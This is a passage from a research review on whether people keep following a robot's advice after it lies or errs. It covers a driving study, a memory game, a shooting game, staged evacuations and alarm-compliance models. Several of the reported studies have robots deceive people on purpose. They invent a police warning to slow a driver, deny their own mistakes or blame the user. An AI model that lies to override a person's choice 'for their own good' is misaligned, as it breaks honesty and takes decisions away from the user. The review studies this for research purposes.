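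In the driving study, the robot also appeals to a more important norm when it explains that it lied to keep an upset driver from driving recklessly. This could be why the explanation did best among the replies that admitted the lie. Esposito and colleagues describe a larger study by Andres Rosero (2023), with 1,565 participants, in which people blamed a robot less if it justified its actions by referring to its own mental states. They also lost less trust in its morality after such a justification, even if they disagreed with what it had done.

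But a driver might reply that getting their friend to hospital mattered more than a slightly safer drive, and that the robot should not have made the choice for them. Such a driver would understand why the robot had lied and still expect it to act against their wishes in the next emergency.

People's approval also depends on how specific the question is. The older adults in Shim and Arkin's feedback experiment found it hard to judge general statements, such as that a robot should always be honest. They became slightly more accepting when asked about deception used only to benefit people in particular settings, such as medicine or search and rescue. The students in the reaction game also accepted lying by the robot they had played with more than lying by robots in general. Asking only whether robots should ever lie could therefore underestimate how many people would accept a particular lie.

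Even so, people can approve of a robot's lie without believing what it says next. The daughter of the woman with Alzheimer's disease might be grateful that the robot comforted her mother, but still ask a nurse whether her mother has taken her medicine.

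## What people do the next time the robot advises them

No published experiment appears to have had people drive again after they learned that the robot had made up its claim about police. Rogers's dissertation on the aftermath of deception is the most likely place for such a follow-up, but its abstract mentions neither driving nor a second round of advice. So there are no known figures for speed, compliance or trust on a second drive after any of the five replies.

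The closest evidence comes from experiments in which a robot lied or made an error and people then chose whether to follow it, entrust something to it or take revenge on it. The robots lied only in games with little at stake. In the experiments with urgency at all similar to that of the drive, the robot had made an error rather than lied.

### After a lie

The study that comes closest to testing advice from a robot that has lied used a memory game, in which players turn over cards to find matching pairs. Rossi, Esposito and colleagues (2023), in *ERROR*, had a robot help 37 players by suggesting where to look. The software recorded which cards each player had turned over and when, and fitted its suggestions to what the player probably remembered. The robot gave 20 players only honest suggestions, but deliberately suggested the wrong card to the other 17 a fifth of the time. The researchers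 kept the share of wrong suggestions low because they thought people would never come to trust a robot that was always wrong.

Players who received more wrong suggestions in the game tended to accept the robot's advice less often. The correlation was −0.48 on Kendall's tau-b, a rank-based measure that would be −1 if players who received more wrong suggestions always accepted fewer. The deceived players also rated the robot about 0.9 standard deviations less reliable, and their faith in its ability to handle something new was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

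But some of the fall in acceptance may not have been due to distrust. A player who remembers where a card is will reject a wrong suggestion even if they still think the robot is usually right. To show that players had become wary, the researchers would need to compare how often the two groups accepted correct suggestions, and *ERROR* gives no such figures. Causation could also run the other way, because people who ignore good advice take longer to find all the pairs, which gives the robot more chances to mislead them.

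Not all the players recognised that the robot meant to deceive them. Those who didn't may have treated it as merely unreliable, so the game can't show how people respond to advice from a robot they know to be a liar. The players also had much more evidence to judge by than the drivers did. A player sees within seconds whether a suggestion was right and soon gets another, while a driver on a second trip would have only a single false report. And a player who wrongly refuses a suggestion loses only a turn.

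Wijnen and colleagues also measured behaviour in their experiment, in which a robot denied its own mistake and blamed the person working with it. Esposito and colleagues report that the 14 participants gave the robot significantly fewer tokens in a trust game afterwards. In a typical trust game, a player hands over tokens that grow in value, and the partner decides how many to give back. Handing over fewer suggests that the player expects less in return.

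Players may also have entrusted fewer tokens to the robot because they were annoyed at being blamed unfairly. Esposito and colleagues describe no group in which the robot made the same mistake and admitted it, so the fall could be due to the mistake, the lie, the insult or some combination. Entrusting tokens to a robot also differs from following its advice. A driver might refuse to lend the assistant money but still slow down when it reports police.

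Blame doesn't always have this effect. In *It's (Not) Your Fault! Blame and Trust Repair in Human-Agent Cooperation* (2017), people worked with an on-screen character that responded to a supposed failure either by blaming itself and apologising or by blaming the user. The paper reports that combining blame with trust repair let people continue to cooperate without trusting or liking the character less. One possible reason is that the failure was only alleged. If users couldn't tell who was at fault, they had no proof that the character had said anything false.

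People can learn the pattern when a robot deceives them repeatedly. Esposito and colleagues describe a second experiment by Dragan and colleagues, in which 51 people tried to predict which target a robot was reaching for. One strategy was to exaggerate a movement towards the wrong target before switching to the right one. This fooled people at first, but they adapted over several trials. When the robot mixed honest and misleading movements, they remained uncertain.

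Drivers would soon learn to ignore an assistant that falsely reported police on every trip. But if it did so on only one trip in five, a driver who ignored every warning would miss four real ones for each false one they avoided. After a single false report, the driver doesn't know whether the assistant always lies or only does so occasionally.

Some people don't seem to mind playing with a robot that lies. The 24 students in the reaction game run by Vázquez and colleagues were no less keen to play again after learning that the robot had been announcing false winners. However, this is only what they said they wanted, and people can enjoy a game with someone they don't believe. The gambling game with two robot lamps could have given better evidence, but Heimann Saadon and colleagues gave the false advice only in the last round, so nobody had to decide whether to take the Advisor's next tip.

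### A promise broken by accident or on purpose

None of these experiments compares a lie with an error while keeping everything else the same. *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019) came close. In that study, 82 people, aged 21 on average, played ten one-minute rounds of a shooting game against a humanoid robot called Echo. In some rounds, one player received a power-up that could either blast asteroids for points or freeze the other player's spaceship for 15 seconds. Before the third round, Echo promised not to freeze the participant's spaceship, but then froze it.

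The researchers programmed Echo to break its promise in every version of the game, but they varied how the violation looked. Half the participants heard Echo exclaim that it had hit the wrong button, and the other half heard it celebrate. After the round, Echo either apologised or denied having pressed the button. In the fourth round, each participant received a power-up and could freeze Echo in return. After all ten rounds, participants rated their trust in Echo from 1 to 7.

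| How the violation looked | Echo's reply | Froze Echo in the next round | Average trust rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Apology | 3 of 21 (14%) | 3.5 |
| Accidental | Denial | 6 of 21 (29%) | 2.7 |
| Deliberate | Apology | 6 of 20 (30%) | 2.9 |
| Deliberate | Denial | 12 of 20 (60%) | about 3.2 |

Sebo and colleagues don't report the last rating, but it follows from the averages they give for participants who froze Echo in the fourth round and for those who didn't.

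Whether Echo seemed to have acted deliberately made a clear difference at first. In the fourth round, 45% of participants froze Echo if it had celebrated, compared with 21% if it had claimed to have hit the wrong button. The difference disappeared over the two later rounds in which participants received a power-up, when the figures were about 19% and 21%. Echo's behaviour may partly explain this. In the eighth round it received another power-up and used it on the asteroids, which gave people some reason to forgive it before their final choice.

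Taking revenge also meant giving up points, since blasting asteroids earned participants about 90 points on average and freezing Echo only about 58. But not everyone who froze Echo was angry with it. Freezing also stops an opponent from scoring for a quarter of the round, and most participants mentioned strategy when they explained their choices. Sebo and colleagues had no group in which Echo kept its promise, so nobody knows how many people would have frozen it if it had.

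Overall, people who froze Echo at the first opportunity gave it an average trust rating of 2.7, compared with 3.3 among those who didn't. But participants who saw Echo celebrate and then deny everything were the most likely to retaliate, even though their average trust rating was the second highest of the four groups. The questionnaires alone would not have shown how strongly this group reacted. The two measures were taken at different times, though, and Sebo and colleagues suggest that the freezing was an immediate reaction while the ratings were more considered.

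Participants also rated how strongly they agreed that Echo had lied to them. Among those who had seen it celebrate, agreement averaged 6.5 out of 7 if Echo then apologised for breaking its promise, but only 5.1 if it denied pressing the button. The denial was a second lie, but it made people less sure that Echo had lied earlier. This resembles the driving study, where admitting the lie reduced people's trust in the robot.

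Predicting how people would behave on a second drive from this game would be risky, because Echo never gave anyone advice. Participants gave up a few points to punish Echo by freezing it, whereas a driver who ignored the next police warning out of spite would be risking their friend's life.

### After an error, on a screen

Studies of robots that guide people out of buildings involve the choices most similar to those in the drive. Much of this research comes from Georgia Tech, including work by Ayanna Howard, who co-wrote the driving study. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, had people find their way out of two virtual mazes. Before each maze, participants chose whether to have a robot guide them. In the first maze, the robot either led them straight to the exit in about 30 seconds, took a roundabout route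 to it in about 90, or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. To add time pressure, the researchers offered a bonus for a quick escape in one experiment (106 participants) and made survival in the story depend on getting out in time in another (129 participants).

When the robot performed badly, the share of participants who said they trusted it fell by 53%. Whether participants chose to use the robot closely matched whether they said they trusted it, with a phi coefficient of 0.745. Phi measures how well two yes-or-no answers agree and has a maximum of 1. If half the participants had trusted the robot and half had used it, this would mean that trust and use matched for about 87% of them.

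The match between participants' stated trust and their choice to use the robot may be closer than if the researchers had asked about trust first. Participants chose whether to use the robot and walked through the maze before they were asked whether they had trusted it. Someone who had just turned down the robot's help would have seemed inconsistent if they then said they had trusted it.

The pilot tests for this study also show how long people can follow a failing robot without noticing that it is failing. In one version, the robot searched the whole maze except for the exit's location, then started again. Some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes. The researchers dropped this version and several others because participants, like the drivers on their first trip, took too long to notice the problem.

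A second online experiment measured whether people would follow a robot's directions after an error, which is closer to taking its advice. Robinette, Howard and Wagner, in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, had participants follow a robot through a virtual office to a meeting room, either directly or with a detour through another room. Participants then read that a fire alarm had gone off and they would not survive unless they got out quickly. A clock counted down from 30 seconds while the robot pointed to an unmarked exit. Another exit, about as far away, had a sign over it.

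| Route to the meeting room | Participants | Followed the robot in the fire | Said they trusted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 56 | 71% | 66% |
| Detour | 58 | 24% | 21% |

A harmless detour reduced the number of people who followed the robot by about two thirds, and trust fell by almost the same proportion. However, people could easily do without the robot because a sign showed another way out. Across the whole experiment, 126 of the 149 people who ignored the robot went to the nearby marked exit.

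Some of the 14 participants (24%) who followed the robot after the detour may not have thought it had done anything wrong. When the researchers asked, 21 of the 58 participants said it had done a good job of guiding them to the meeting room. If most of the 14 were among those 21, almost nobody who noticed the error followed the robot again.

### After an error, in a staged fire

The same researchers and two colleagues then moved from the screen to a real building, where they staged an emergency with artificial smoke and fire alarms. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) reports that all 26 volunteers followed the robot, including 13 who had watched it guide them badly a few minutes before.

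All 13 people followed the robot, compared with 24% in the online virtual office. Thirteen is a small sample, but the true share who would follow the robot is probably above three quarters.

The two experiments differed in many ways, so it is hard to say which differences mattered. The one in the building used a physical robot and real smoke, and many of its participants were young university students. The online participants were paid workers at their own computers. The researchers considered several explanations that have little to do with trust. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, they wondered whether participants knew they weren't in danger, were being polite to the robot, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment.

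The last of these possibilities is a serious problem. Someone who believes the experiment requires them to follow the robot will do so however badly it has performed, and even if they know it has lied. That belief would also explain why there was no difference between the 13 people who had seen the robot fail and the 13 who hadn't. Online participants had less reason to think this way, because they read that they could take any path and that their pay didn't depend on their choice.

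The researchers ran further trials to find out what would make people stop following the robot. Only errors during the emergency itself worked, and not on everyone. When the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, most people still didn't leave the way they had come in. Many of them may have stayed where they were, but The Christian Science Monitor reports that some went towards the room, although furniture blocked the way.

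These trials show that the staged fire is a poor guide to how drivers would behave on a second drive. The 13 volunteers had seen the robot fail at an unimportant task, and could reasonably hope that it would do better in a fire. The drivers learned that the robot had misled them during an emergency, about the only thing it had told them. In that respect, they were more like the people in the further trials, some of whom stopped following the robot. But those people could see that something was wrong while they were deciding what to do, whereas on a second drive the road would look the same whether or not the robot was lying.

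Maha Salem and colleagues found that people were similarly willing to go along with a faulty robot in a calmer setting. In their experiment, as Robinette and colleagues describe it, a robot made errors and then asked participants to do something odd, and they did it. As in the staged fire, people may have obeyed because they thought the request was part of the experiment.

### When an apology changes behaviour

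The robot's reply in the driving study could have affected people's next drive only if words can change behaviour after a robot breaks people's trust. The virtual office experiment tested this. In some versions, after the detour, the robot apologised for taking so long or promised to be a better guide. It did this either on arrival at the meeting room or later, after the alarm went off, when it asked participants to follow it again.

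Apologising or making a promise right after the detour had no significant effect on how many people followed the robot. When the robot did either during the fire instead, about the same share of people followed it as followed the robot that had never taken a detour. Robinette and colleagues hadn't expected this, because only a short question and a paragraph about the emergency separated the two moments. They suggest that a promise about "this time" is more convincing because it commits the robot to something definite, whereas there may never be a "next time".

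The evidence on timing is stronger for promises than for apologies. The late promise worked significantly better than the early one, but the difference between the two apologies could be due to chance. Each of these four groups had only 25 to 34 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of the early messages.

How the researchers selected participants may also have made the messages look more effective than they were. They excluded 29% of participants for failing to identify what the robot had said. The groups that received no message had nothing to identify, so most of the excluded people must have come from the groups that did receive one. People who missed the message were probably paying little attention to the robot and would have been less likely to follow its advice.

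In the driving study, all five replies came straight after drivers learned that there had been no police. In the virtual office, an apology made that early had no measurable effect on what people did next. The bare apology that protected trust best in 2023 might therefore have done little to make drivers heed the robot's next police warning, especially if a day or a week had passed. More people might slow down if the assistant apologised for the earlier report while giving the new one.

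A third kind of message in the virtual office is more worrying. During the fire, the robot told some participants that its exit was closer, and significantly more of them followed it than in the group that heard nothing after the detour. The two exits were about equally far away, so the claim wasn't necessarily true, and participants didn't try to check it. A robot that had just led people the wrong way could persuade them to follow it again by giving a reason, even an unsupported one.

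With 30 seconds left, they had little time to check. A driver who hears "there are police ahead, and this time I can see them" would have similarly little time.

All of this concerns errors, but an experiment on trust between people suggests that lies are harder to make up for. Robinette and colleagues describe a study by Maurice Schweitzer and colleagues in which participants could invest money in a partner, who then let them down through either an apparently honest mistake or a deceptive strategy. If the partner promised to do better, participants forgave the mistake but not the deception. An apology without a promise had no effect. If people treat robots the same way, the late promise that worked well after a detour might fail after a lie about a speed trap.

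Sebo and colleagues' game provides the best evidence on whether people treat a robot differently when its violation seems deliberate, and the evidence is mixed. People retaliated more when Echo seemed to have broken its promise deliberately. After an apology, however, 30% retaliated when the violation seemed deliberate and 14% when it seemed accidental, a difference that could be due to chance. By the later rounds, it made no difference whether the violation had seemed deliberate.

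### After several violations

A driver who kept using the same assistant might catch it in more than one false report. Research on repeated violations of trust relies mostly on people's stated opinions. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) summarises an experiment in which, after a robot had violated people's trust three times, no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored their opinion of its ability or integrity. Denials consistently did worst, and the other three did about equally well.

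*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured people's trust at the start of a series of construction-style tasks, after the robot succeeded, after it failed, after it apologised, and again after a short pause for reflection. The apology improved people's view of how the robot communicated more than their view of whether it could do the job. After as few as two errors, people became less willing to give the robot work again.

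Willingness to give the robot more work is closer to behaviour than a trust rating is, but it is still self-reported. People who say they would give a robot no more work may still give it some when they are busy and nobody else is free. Participants aged 18 to 24 gained and lost trust most sharply, and soon lost the trust that the apology had restored, while the repair lasted longer among those aged 25 to 30. This age difference matters when comparing the other experiments, because Sebo and colleagues' participants and the in-person drivers were mostly in the younger group.

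Researchers are still planning studies that rely only on questionnaires. *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust* (2026) describes an online box-sorting task in which a robot makes an error and then apologises, with or without a joke. Participants will then rate their trust, how far it has recovered and whether they intend to use the robot again. If they also sorted another set of boxes and could accept or refuse the robot's help, the study would show whether their choices match their answers.

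### The experiments side by side

The table includes only experiments that measured behaviour after a violation, plus the driving study for comparison. The changes for the memory game and the virtual office are differences between people who experienced the violation and people who didn't.

| Experiment | Lie or error | Stakes | Time pressure | Change in trust | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
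| Driving study | Lie | A friend's life, in the story | High | Fell after every reply | Not measured |
| Memory game, Rossi and colleagues | Lie, which some players didn't recognise | A card game | None reported | Lower | Accepted fewer suggestions |
| Trust game, Wijnen and colleagues | Lie about an error | Tokens | None reported | Fell | Gave fewer tokens |
| Shooting game, Sebo and colleagues | Broken promise that looked accidental or deliberate | Points | One-minute rounds | Varied with the reply | 14% to 60% retaliated at first |
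| Virtual mazes, Robinette and colleagues | Error | A bonus, or survival in the story | High | Fell by 53% | Most refused to use the robot again |
| Virtual office, Robinette and colleagues | Error | Survival in the story | 30 seconds | 21% trusted it, against 66% | 24% followed it, against 71% |
| Staged fire, Robinette and others | Error | Apparent danger from a fire | High | Not known | None: all 13 followed it |

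Everyone may have followed the robot in the staged fire because the danger seemed real, the robot was physically present, there was no obvious alternative, or they felt pressure to do what the experiment seemed to require. Time pressure alone can't explain it, because people in the virtual office had half a minute to escape and most of them still stopped following the robot after one detour. The kind of violation can't explain it either, because the robot had guided people badly in both experiments.

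The driving study shares features with both. Most of its participants sat at home in front of a screen, like those in the virtual office, so many might well ignore the robot on a second simulated drive. But the virtual office had a sign pointing to another exit, while a driver who rejects the robot's warning has nothing similar to check and still has to guess whether police are around the next bend.

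Among the experiments with lies, people cooperated less with the robot in the memory game and the trust game, where they lost very little by refusing. These results are therefore weak evidence that drivers would ignore a second warning, when wrongly ignoring it could get them stopped by police on the way to hospital. No experiment in the table put people under pressure, let them discover that a robot had lied to them, and then had it advise them again.

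## Why trust can fall while behaviour stays the same

A driver who has learned that the robot made up a warning about police may trust it less and still slow down at its next warning. No experiment has shown drivers doing this, but it could be sensible. Trust can fall by degrees, but the driver has only two options, keeping to the limit or not, so even a large loss of trust may not change which is better.

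### When a doubtful warning is still worth obeying

In an invented example, keeping to 20 mph makes the drive four minutes longer, and a police stop takes 15 minutes. A driver who obeys the robot always loses four minutes. A driver who speeds loses nothing on a clear road and 15 minutes if there are police, so their average loss is 15 minutes multiplied by the chance of police. Obeying therefore saves time on average if that chance is above 4/15, or about 27%. (The earlier example had a threshold of 30% because it assumed a shorter drive and a quicker stop.)

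The chance that police are present after a warning depends on how common police are and how often the robot is wrong. Suppose police are present on 10% of trips, and the robot warns of them on 90% of those trips. In 1,000 trips, it gives 90 true warnings. If it also warns of police on 5% of the 900 trips without police, it gives 45 false warnings, so 90 of its 135 warnings are true (67%). If it warns of police on 20% of those 900 trips, it gives 180 false warnings, so only 90 of its 270 warnings are true (33%).

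Researchers who study alarms call this percentage the positive predictive value. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* defines it as the probability that a signal is present when the system indicates one.

| False reports on empty roads | Chance of police after a warning | Average delay from speeding | Delay from obeying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67% | 10 minutes | 4 minutes |
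| 20% | 33% | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 100%, because the robot always says "police" | 10% | 1.5 minutes | 4 minutes |

Suppose a driver first thinks the robot gives false reports on 5% of empty roads, and then decides the figure is 20%. Their belief in its warnings has halved, and they could reasonably give it a much lower trust rating. Yet obeying is still the better choice, although it now saves one minute on average instead of six. Speeding becomes better only if the robot reports police on more than 27.5% of empty roads. If it says "police" on every trip, the chance of police after a warning is still 10%, so the driver should ignore the warning.

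The same reasoning applies to other warning systems. *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* uses a decision tree to compare the expected costs of responding to software that monitors for computer break-ins and of ignoring it. Sometimes the best decision is the opposite of the software's recommendation, so it can be right to ignore an alarm even when the system is worth having.

Drivers will also disagree about how long a police stop takes. If driving slowly adds four minutes to everyone's trip, only people who expect a stop to take between 6 and 12 minutes should obey when the chance of police is 67% but speed when it is 33%. People who expect a longer stop should obey in both cases, and people who expect a shorter one should speed in both. A fall in trust could therefore change the behaviour of many drivers or almost none, depending on how many were close to the threshold.

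A lie could reduce belief in the warning much more than an occasional error would, because a driver who has caught the robot lying in one emergency may suspect that it says "police" in every emergency. Suppose the driver believes that, if this suspicion is wrong, the robot gives false reports on only 5% of empty roads. With the figures above, the driver should stop obeying once they think there is more than about a one in four chance that the suspicion is right. So the threshold explains why people might keep obeying a robot they trust less, but it doesn't imply that they will obey one they think is a habitual liar.

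### Whether people reason like this

Few drivers would do this arithmetic, and people often get similar problems wrong. *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* describes a question about a camera that looks for 10 criminals in a city with 10,000 innocent people. The camera raises the alarm for 70% of the criminals and 30% of the innocent people it sees. Most alarms are false because nearly everyone is innocent, but people tend to focus on the camera's accuracy and conclude that an alarm probably means a criminal.

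A driver who similarly ignored how rare police are might assume, before the warning, that police and an empty road are equally likely. If the robot gave false reports on 5% of empty roads, the driver would put the chance of police at 95% after a warning. If it gave them on 20%, the driver would put the chance at 82%. Even if the robot said "police" every time, the driver would put the chance at 50%, well above the 27% needed to justify slowing down. This mistake would make drivers' behaviour even less sensitive to a loss of trust than the threshold alone does.

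With other habits, drivers would change their behaviour more. In alarm experiments, people generally respond less often as the share of true alarms falls, and some roughly match their response rate to that share. If drivers did this, they would obey about two thirds of the warnings when 67% were true and about one third when 33% were. Compliance would halve along with belief, although obeying every warning would save more time in both cases.

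Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek treat responding to alarms as a decision under uncertainty. In their four laboratory experiments, frequent false alarms led people to ignore many alarms, but this happened much less when people could check whether an alarm was true. The drivers had no way to check, so false reports could more easily discourage them from following the robot's advice.

It's also possible that people adjust to a system's accuracy without trust playing any part. In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey explain that most theories assume people notice how reliable an alarm is, trust it accordingly, and act on that trust, but that recent research had failed to confirm the role of trust. If accuracy affects trust ratings and behaviour separately, the two will often change together even though neither causes the other, and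 there is no reason to expect them to change by the same amount.

### Trust has parts that move separately

A driver can lose trust in the robot's honesty but not in its ability, so their overall trust rating may fall even if their trust in its ability stays the same or rises.

In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025) found that some ratings of a robot rose while others fell. They built a robot arm that imitates Turkish ice cream sellers, who tease customers by holding out a cone and pulling it away. Each participant received an imitation cone twice, once directly and once after a series of tricks. The researchers analysed ratings from 90 people, who scored the robot on several kinds of trust after each handover.

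| Part of trust | After the tricks, compared with a direct handover |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Lower |
| Competence | Higher |
| Ethics | Lower |
| Transparency | Lower |
| Benevolence | Lower |

The fall in reliability was very large, while the rise in competence was moderate and less certain. Kim and colleagues varied how long the tricks lasted, and the rise was not statistically significant in any of the three versions (short, medium or long) alone. But each version had only about 30 participants, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect at that level. The researchers suggest that people saw the robot's smooth dodging as skilful, even though it made them feel less competent themselves.

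The tricks also made the handover more enjoyable. On average, participants were willing to pay about as much for an ice cream from the robot after the deceptive handover as after the direct one, but those who experienced the longest tricks were willing to pay about $9.90, compared with $4.60 after the direct handover. People can therefore trust a robot less and still want what it offers. However, the payments were hypothetical, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone would follow the robot's advice.

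A false report of police is less likely than a clever dodge to make a robot seem more competent, because the driver sees no skill in it. In the gambling game, people rated a robot as less competent when its bad advice cost them their winnings. But suppose a driver doubts only the robot's honesty and its concern for them. Before the drive, they rate it 6 out of 7 on all five parts of trust. Afterwards, they lower ethics, transparency and benevolence to 3 but leave reliability and competence at 6. The average falls from 6 to 4.2, although their view of the robot's abilities hasn't changed.

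Such a driver might still follow the robot's directions to the hospital but doubt its next report of police. Separating trust into parts therefore helps explain why people might keep using the robot in general, but it explains less well why they would obey the same kind of warning again.

### Complying for reasons other than trust

People can also follow a robot because they feel they have no choice, or because they think they know its purpose. Researchers may miss these reasons if they only ask people whether they trusted the robot. In *More Than Trust*, Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) asked why people would comply. In three small studies of 46 to 50 participants each, a robot that people had never met told them to follow it during a fire alarm, hand over identification, or unplug another robot's internet cable.

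Some people gave reasons related to the robot's design, saying they liked its smooth movements, friendly voice or professional appearance. Other reasons had little to do with design. Some participants invented a role for the robot, such as checking visitors for security. Others were reminded of film robots, including one who thought of the intelligent little robots in *Star Wars* and felt ready to listen.

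The fire alarm gave people the clearest reason to comply without trust. In one of the studies, 94% of participants said they would follow the robot out of the building, while only 26% would hand over their identification and 32% would unplug the cable. One person who would follow it explained that they didn't know where else to go, "so my only option is to follow". Another would rather take the chance that the robot belonged to the organisation than risk being caught in a fire. The second answer is close to the threshold explanation, since someone can follow a robot they doubt if the alternative seems worse.

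Weerawardhana and colleagues use these answers to question the usual interpretation of the staged fire, in which all 26 volunteers followed the robot. The volunteers could in principle have refused, but they may not have felt free to. The experimenters also asked them whether following the robot showed that they trusted it, which may have encouraged them to agree and kept other reasons hidden. Weerawardhana and colleagues argue that compliance is good evidence of trust only if people face a risk and feel free to refuse. The request for identification met both conditions best, and most people refused it.

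By that standard, a police warning is a better test of trust than a fire, because drivers can easily ignore it. But drivers may also follow the warning out of respect for the law or a wish to do what the researchers want, and these motives would not necessarily weaken when the robot's lie came out.

The answers in *More Than Trust* are limited evidence. Participants said what they would do in imagined situations. The researchers did not give them a trust questionnaire, so nobody knows whether people who gave reasons other than trust also trusted the robot. Some of those reasons may be forms of trust, since a person who follows a robot because it looks professional presumably expects it to do its job well. More people were willing to comply when they knew an expert had sent the robot, but one participant who found this reassuring added that "the robot could be lying".

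### The case for treating compliance as trust

Some researchers think compliance shows trust. *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* (Boos, Herzog and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a way of assessing trust through observable behaviour. This is attractive because a driver who loses four minutes by following a warning has shown that they take it seriously, whereas giving a high rating requires no sacrifice. Observation is also often the only option in public places, where researchers can't stop every passer-by to fill in a questionnaire.

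Boos and colleagues measure compliance by comparing what people do after the robot's cue with what they would do without it. In a formula they adopt from research on clinical reminders, people comply if a warning makes them more likely to take a necessary action. If it makes them less likely to take it, they show reactance, the urge to regain a freedom that someone seems to be threatening. Compliance in this sense is closer to reliance as defined earlier.

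A baseline can't rule out motives such as fear of a fine, which a warning may strengthen whether or not people trust the robot. The formula also covers only necessary actions. Slowing down for police who aren't there is unnecessary, so it can count as compliance only under the looser comparison Boos and colleagues also use, between people who receive a cue and people who don't.

The framework allows for motives other than trust. Boos and colleagues say that researchers must interview people to learn their reasons, because observation alone isn't enough. They also cite work suggesting that people's intention to comply with a robot depends on how polite it seems, what they lose by refusing and what they gain by complying. In another experiment they describe, a robot recommended one of two charities. People who trusted the robot more complied more, but compliance didn't predict whether people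 intended to use it again. The experimenters thought people may have followed the robot simply because they didn't mind which charity received the money.

Compliance is reasonable evidence of trust when people give something up by obeying and have no other reason to obey. Refusal can also reflect something other than distrust. If a lie made drivers so angry that fewer of them kept to the limit after a warning than without one, this would be reactance, and their behaviour would have changed more than their beliefs about the road could justify.

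### How closely ratings follow behaviour

If trust were the main reason people follow a system's advice, those who trust it more should follow it more. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested this with students who steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions. An automated aid advised them which way to turn, and they could follow it or choose another course. At the end, they rated how much they had trusted it.

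In the first experiment, with 72 students, the correlation between trust and compliance was 0.45. In the second, with 56, it was 0.59 among students who also saw how confident the aid was in its advice, and 0.67 among those who didn't. A correlation of 1 would mean that compliance rose exactly in line with trust. If the scores in the second experiment followed a bell curve, then in about 70% of randomly chosen pairs of students, the one who trusted the aid more would also have complied more, compared with 50% if there were no correlation.

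Pharmer and colleagues call these correlations relatively low because even the highest leaves more than half of the variation in compliance unexplained. The second experiment had about 28 students in each group, so the true correlations there could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8.

It is also unclear whether trust led students to follow the aid or following it raised their trust ratings. Students gave their ratings after seeing how well their choices turned out over 40 rounds, and those who followed the aid more tended to steer more safely. Some may have trusted the aid because following it had worked, and others may have rated their trust highly to match what they remembered doing.

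Even a perfect correlation between trust and compliance would not show that compliance falls when trust does. If every student's trust rating dropped by two points while their compliance stayed the same, the most trusting students would still comply the most, and the correlation wouldn't change. To learn what happens after a loss of trust, researchers need to compare how ratings and behaviour change under different conditions.

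Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed experiments and found that the average correlation across people between trust in automation and dependence on it was quite low. When researchers made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose about twice as fast as dependence. This is the most direct support for the idea that when trust falls, behaviour can change less than trust does, although it concerns systems that make errors, and people may respond differently to lies. Patton's earlier dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023), lists the automation's accuracy, the difficulty of the task and prior experience alongside trust as influences on dependence.

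A study of a care robot found an even weaker link between ratings and choices. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people a video in which a robot says it is time for someone's 4 pm medicine, but the person remembers that it is due at 5 pm. Participants imagined being that person and chose what to do. Of the 166 who chose one of the two times, 113 (68%) followed the robot.

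Those who followed the robot rated their trust in its performance at an average of 4.68 on a scale from 0 to 7, compared with 4.25 among those who went with the person's memory. For moral trust, which covers qualities such as honesty and concern for the user, the averages were 3.87 and 3.52. Neither difference was statistically significant, but a study of this size could easily have missed real differences this small, so the results don't show that trust was irrelevant.

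Participants' explanations for the disagreement were more strongly related to their choices. Among those who thought the person had made a mistake, such as misremembering the time, 87% followed the robot, compared with 46% of those who blamed the robot and 34% of those who thought somebody else had changed its information. People's choices seem to have depended on whether they believed this particular claim. But they explained the disagreement after choosing, so some may have picked an explanation that justified their choice.

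Trust ratings can also stay the same while behaviour changes. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, had 80 people judge whether images contained more blue or more orange squares. They could change each answer after seeing an automated aid's answer. Over 300 images, the aid's accuracy either rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%.

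People whose aid improved became more willing to switch to its answer, and people whose aid got worse became less willing, while trust ratings stayed flat in both groups. The changes in switching were small, and only the difference between the two groups was statistically significant. People may have responded to changes in the aid's accuracy without noticing them. A perfect aid disagrees with someone only when they are wrong, which is probably when they feel least sure of their answer and most willing to change it.

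Trust and behaviour sometimes change together, including in a car. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, studied 40 people in a driving simulator with a self-driving system that let them watch videos. In one drive the weather was good. In the next, it rained heavily, the car sometimes swerved slightly, and drivers believed that half their payment depended on how well the drive went.

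| Average per drive | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating, from 1 to 7 | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Times the driver took control | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Time spent looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

In a third drive, the car swerved sharply into the next lane. Drivers' trust fell by about a third, and they watched the road more. Once the car was driving properly again, they soon watched the road about as much as they had before the swerve, but their trust took longer to recover.

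Drivers in the simulator could respond gradually. A driver who trusts the car slightly less can look up from a video slightly more often and lose almost nothing by doing so, whereas a driver who hears a police warning has something closer to a single choice between obeying and speeding. This could be why trust and behaviour matched better in the simulator than the threshold example would suggest. The rain and the swerving may also have affected both trust and behaviour directly, since a driver may grab the wheel of a swerving car before thinking about whether they trust it.

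### Telling the explanations apart

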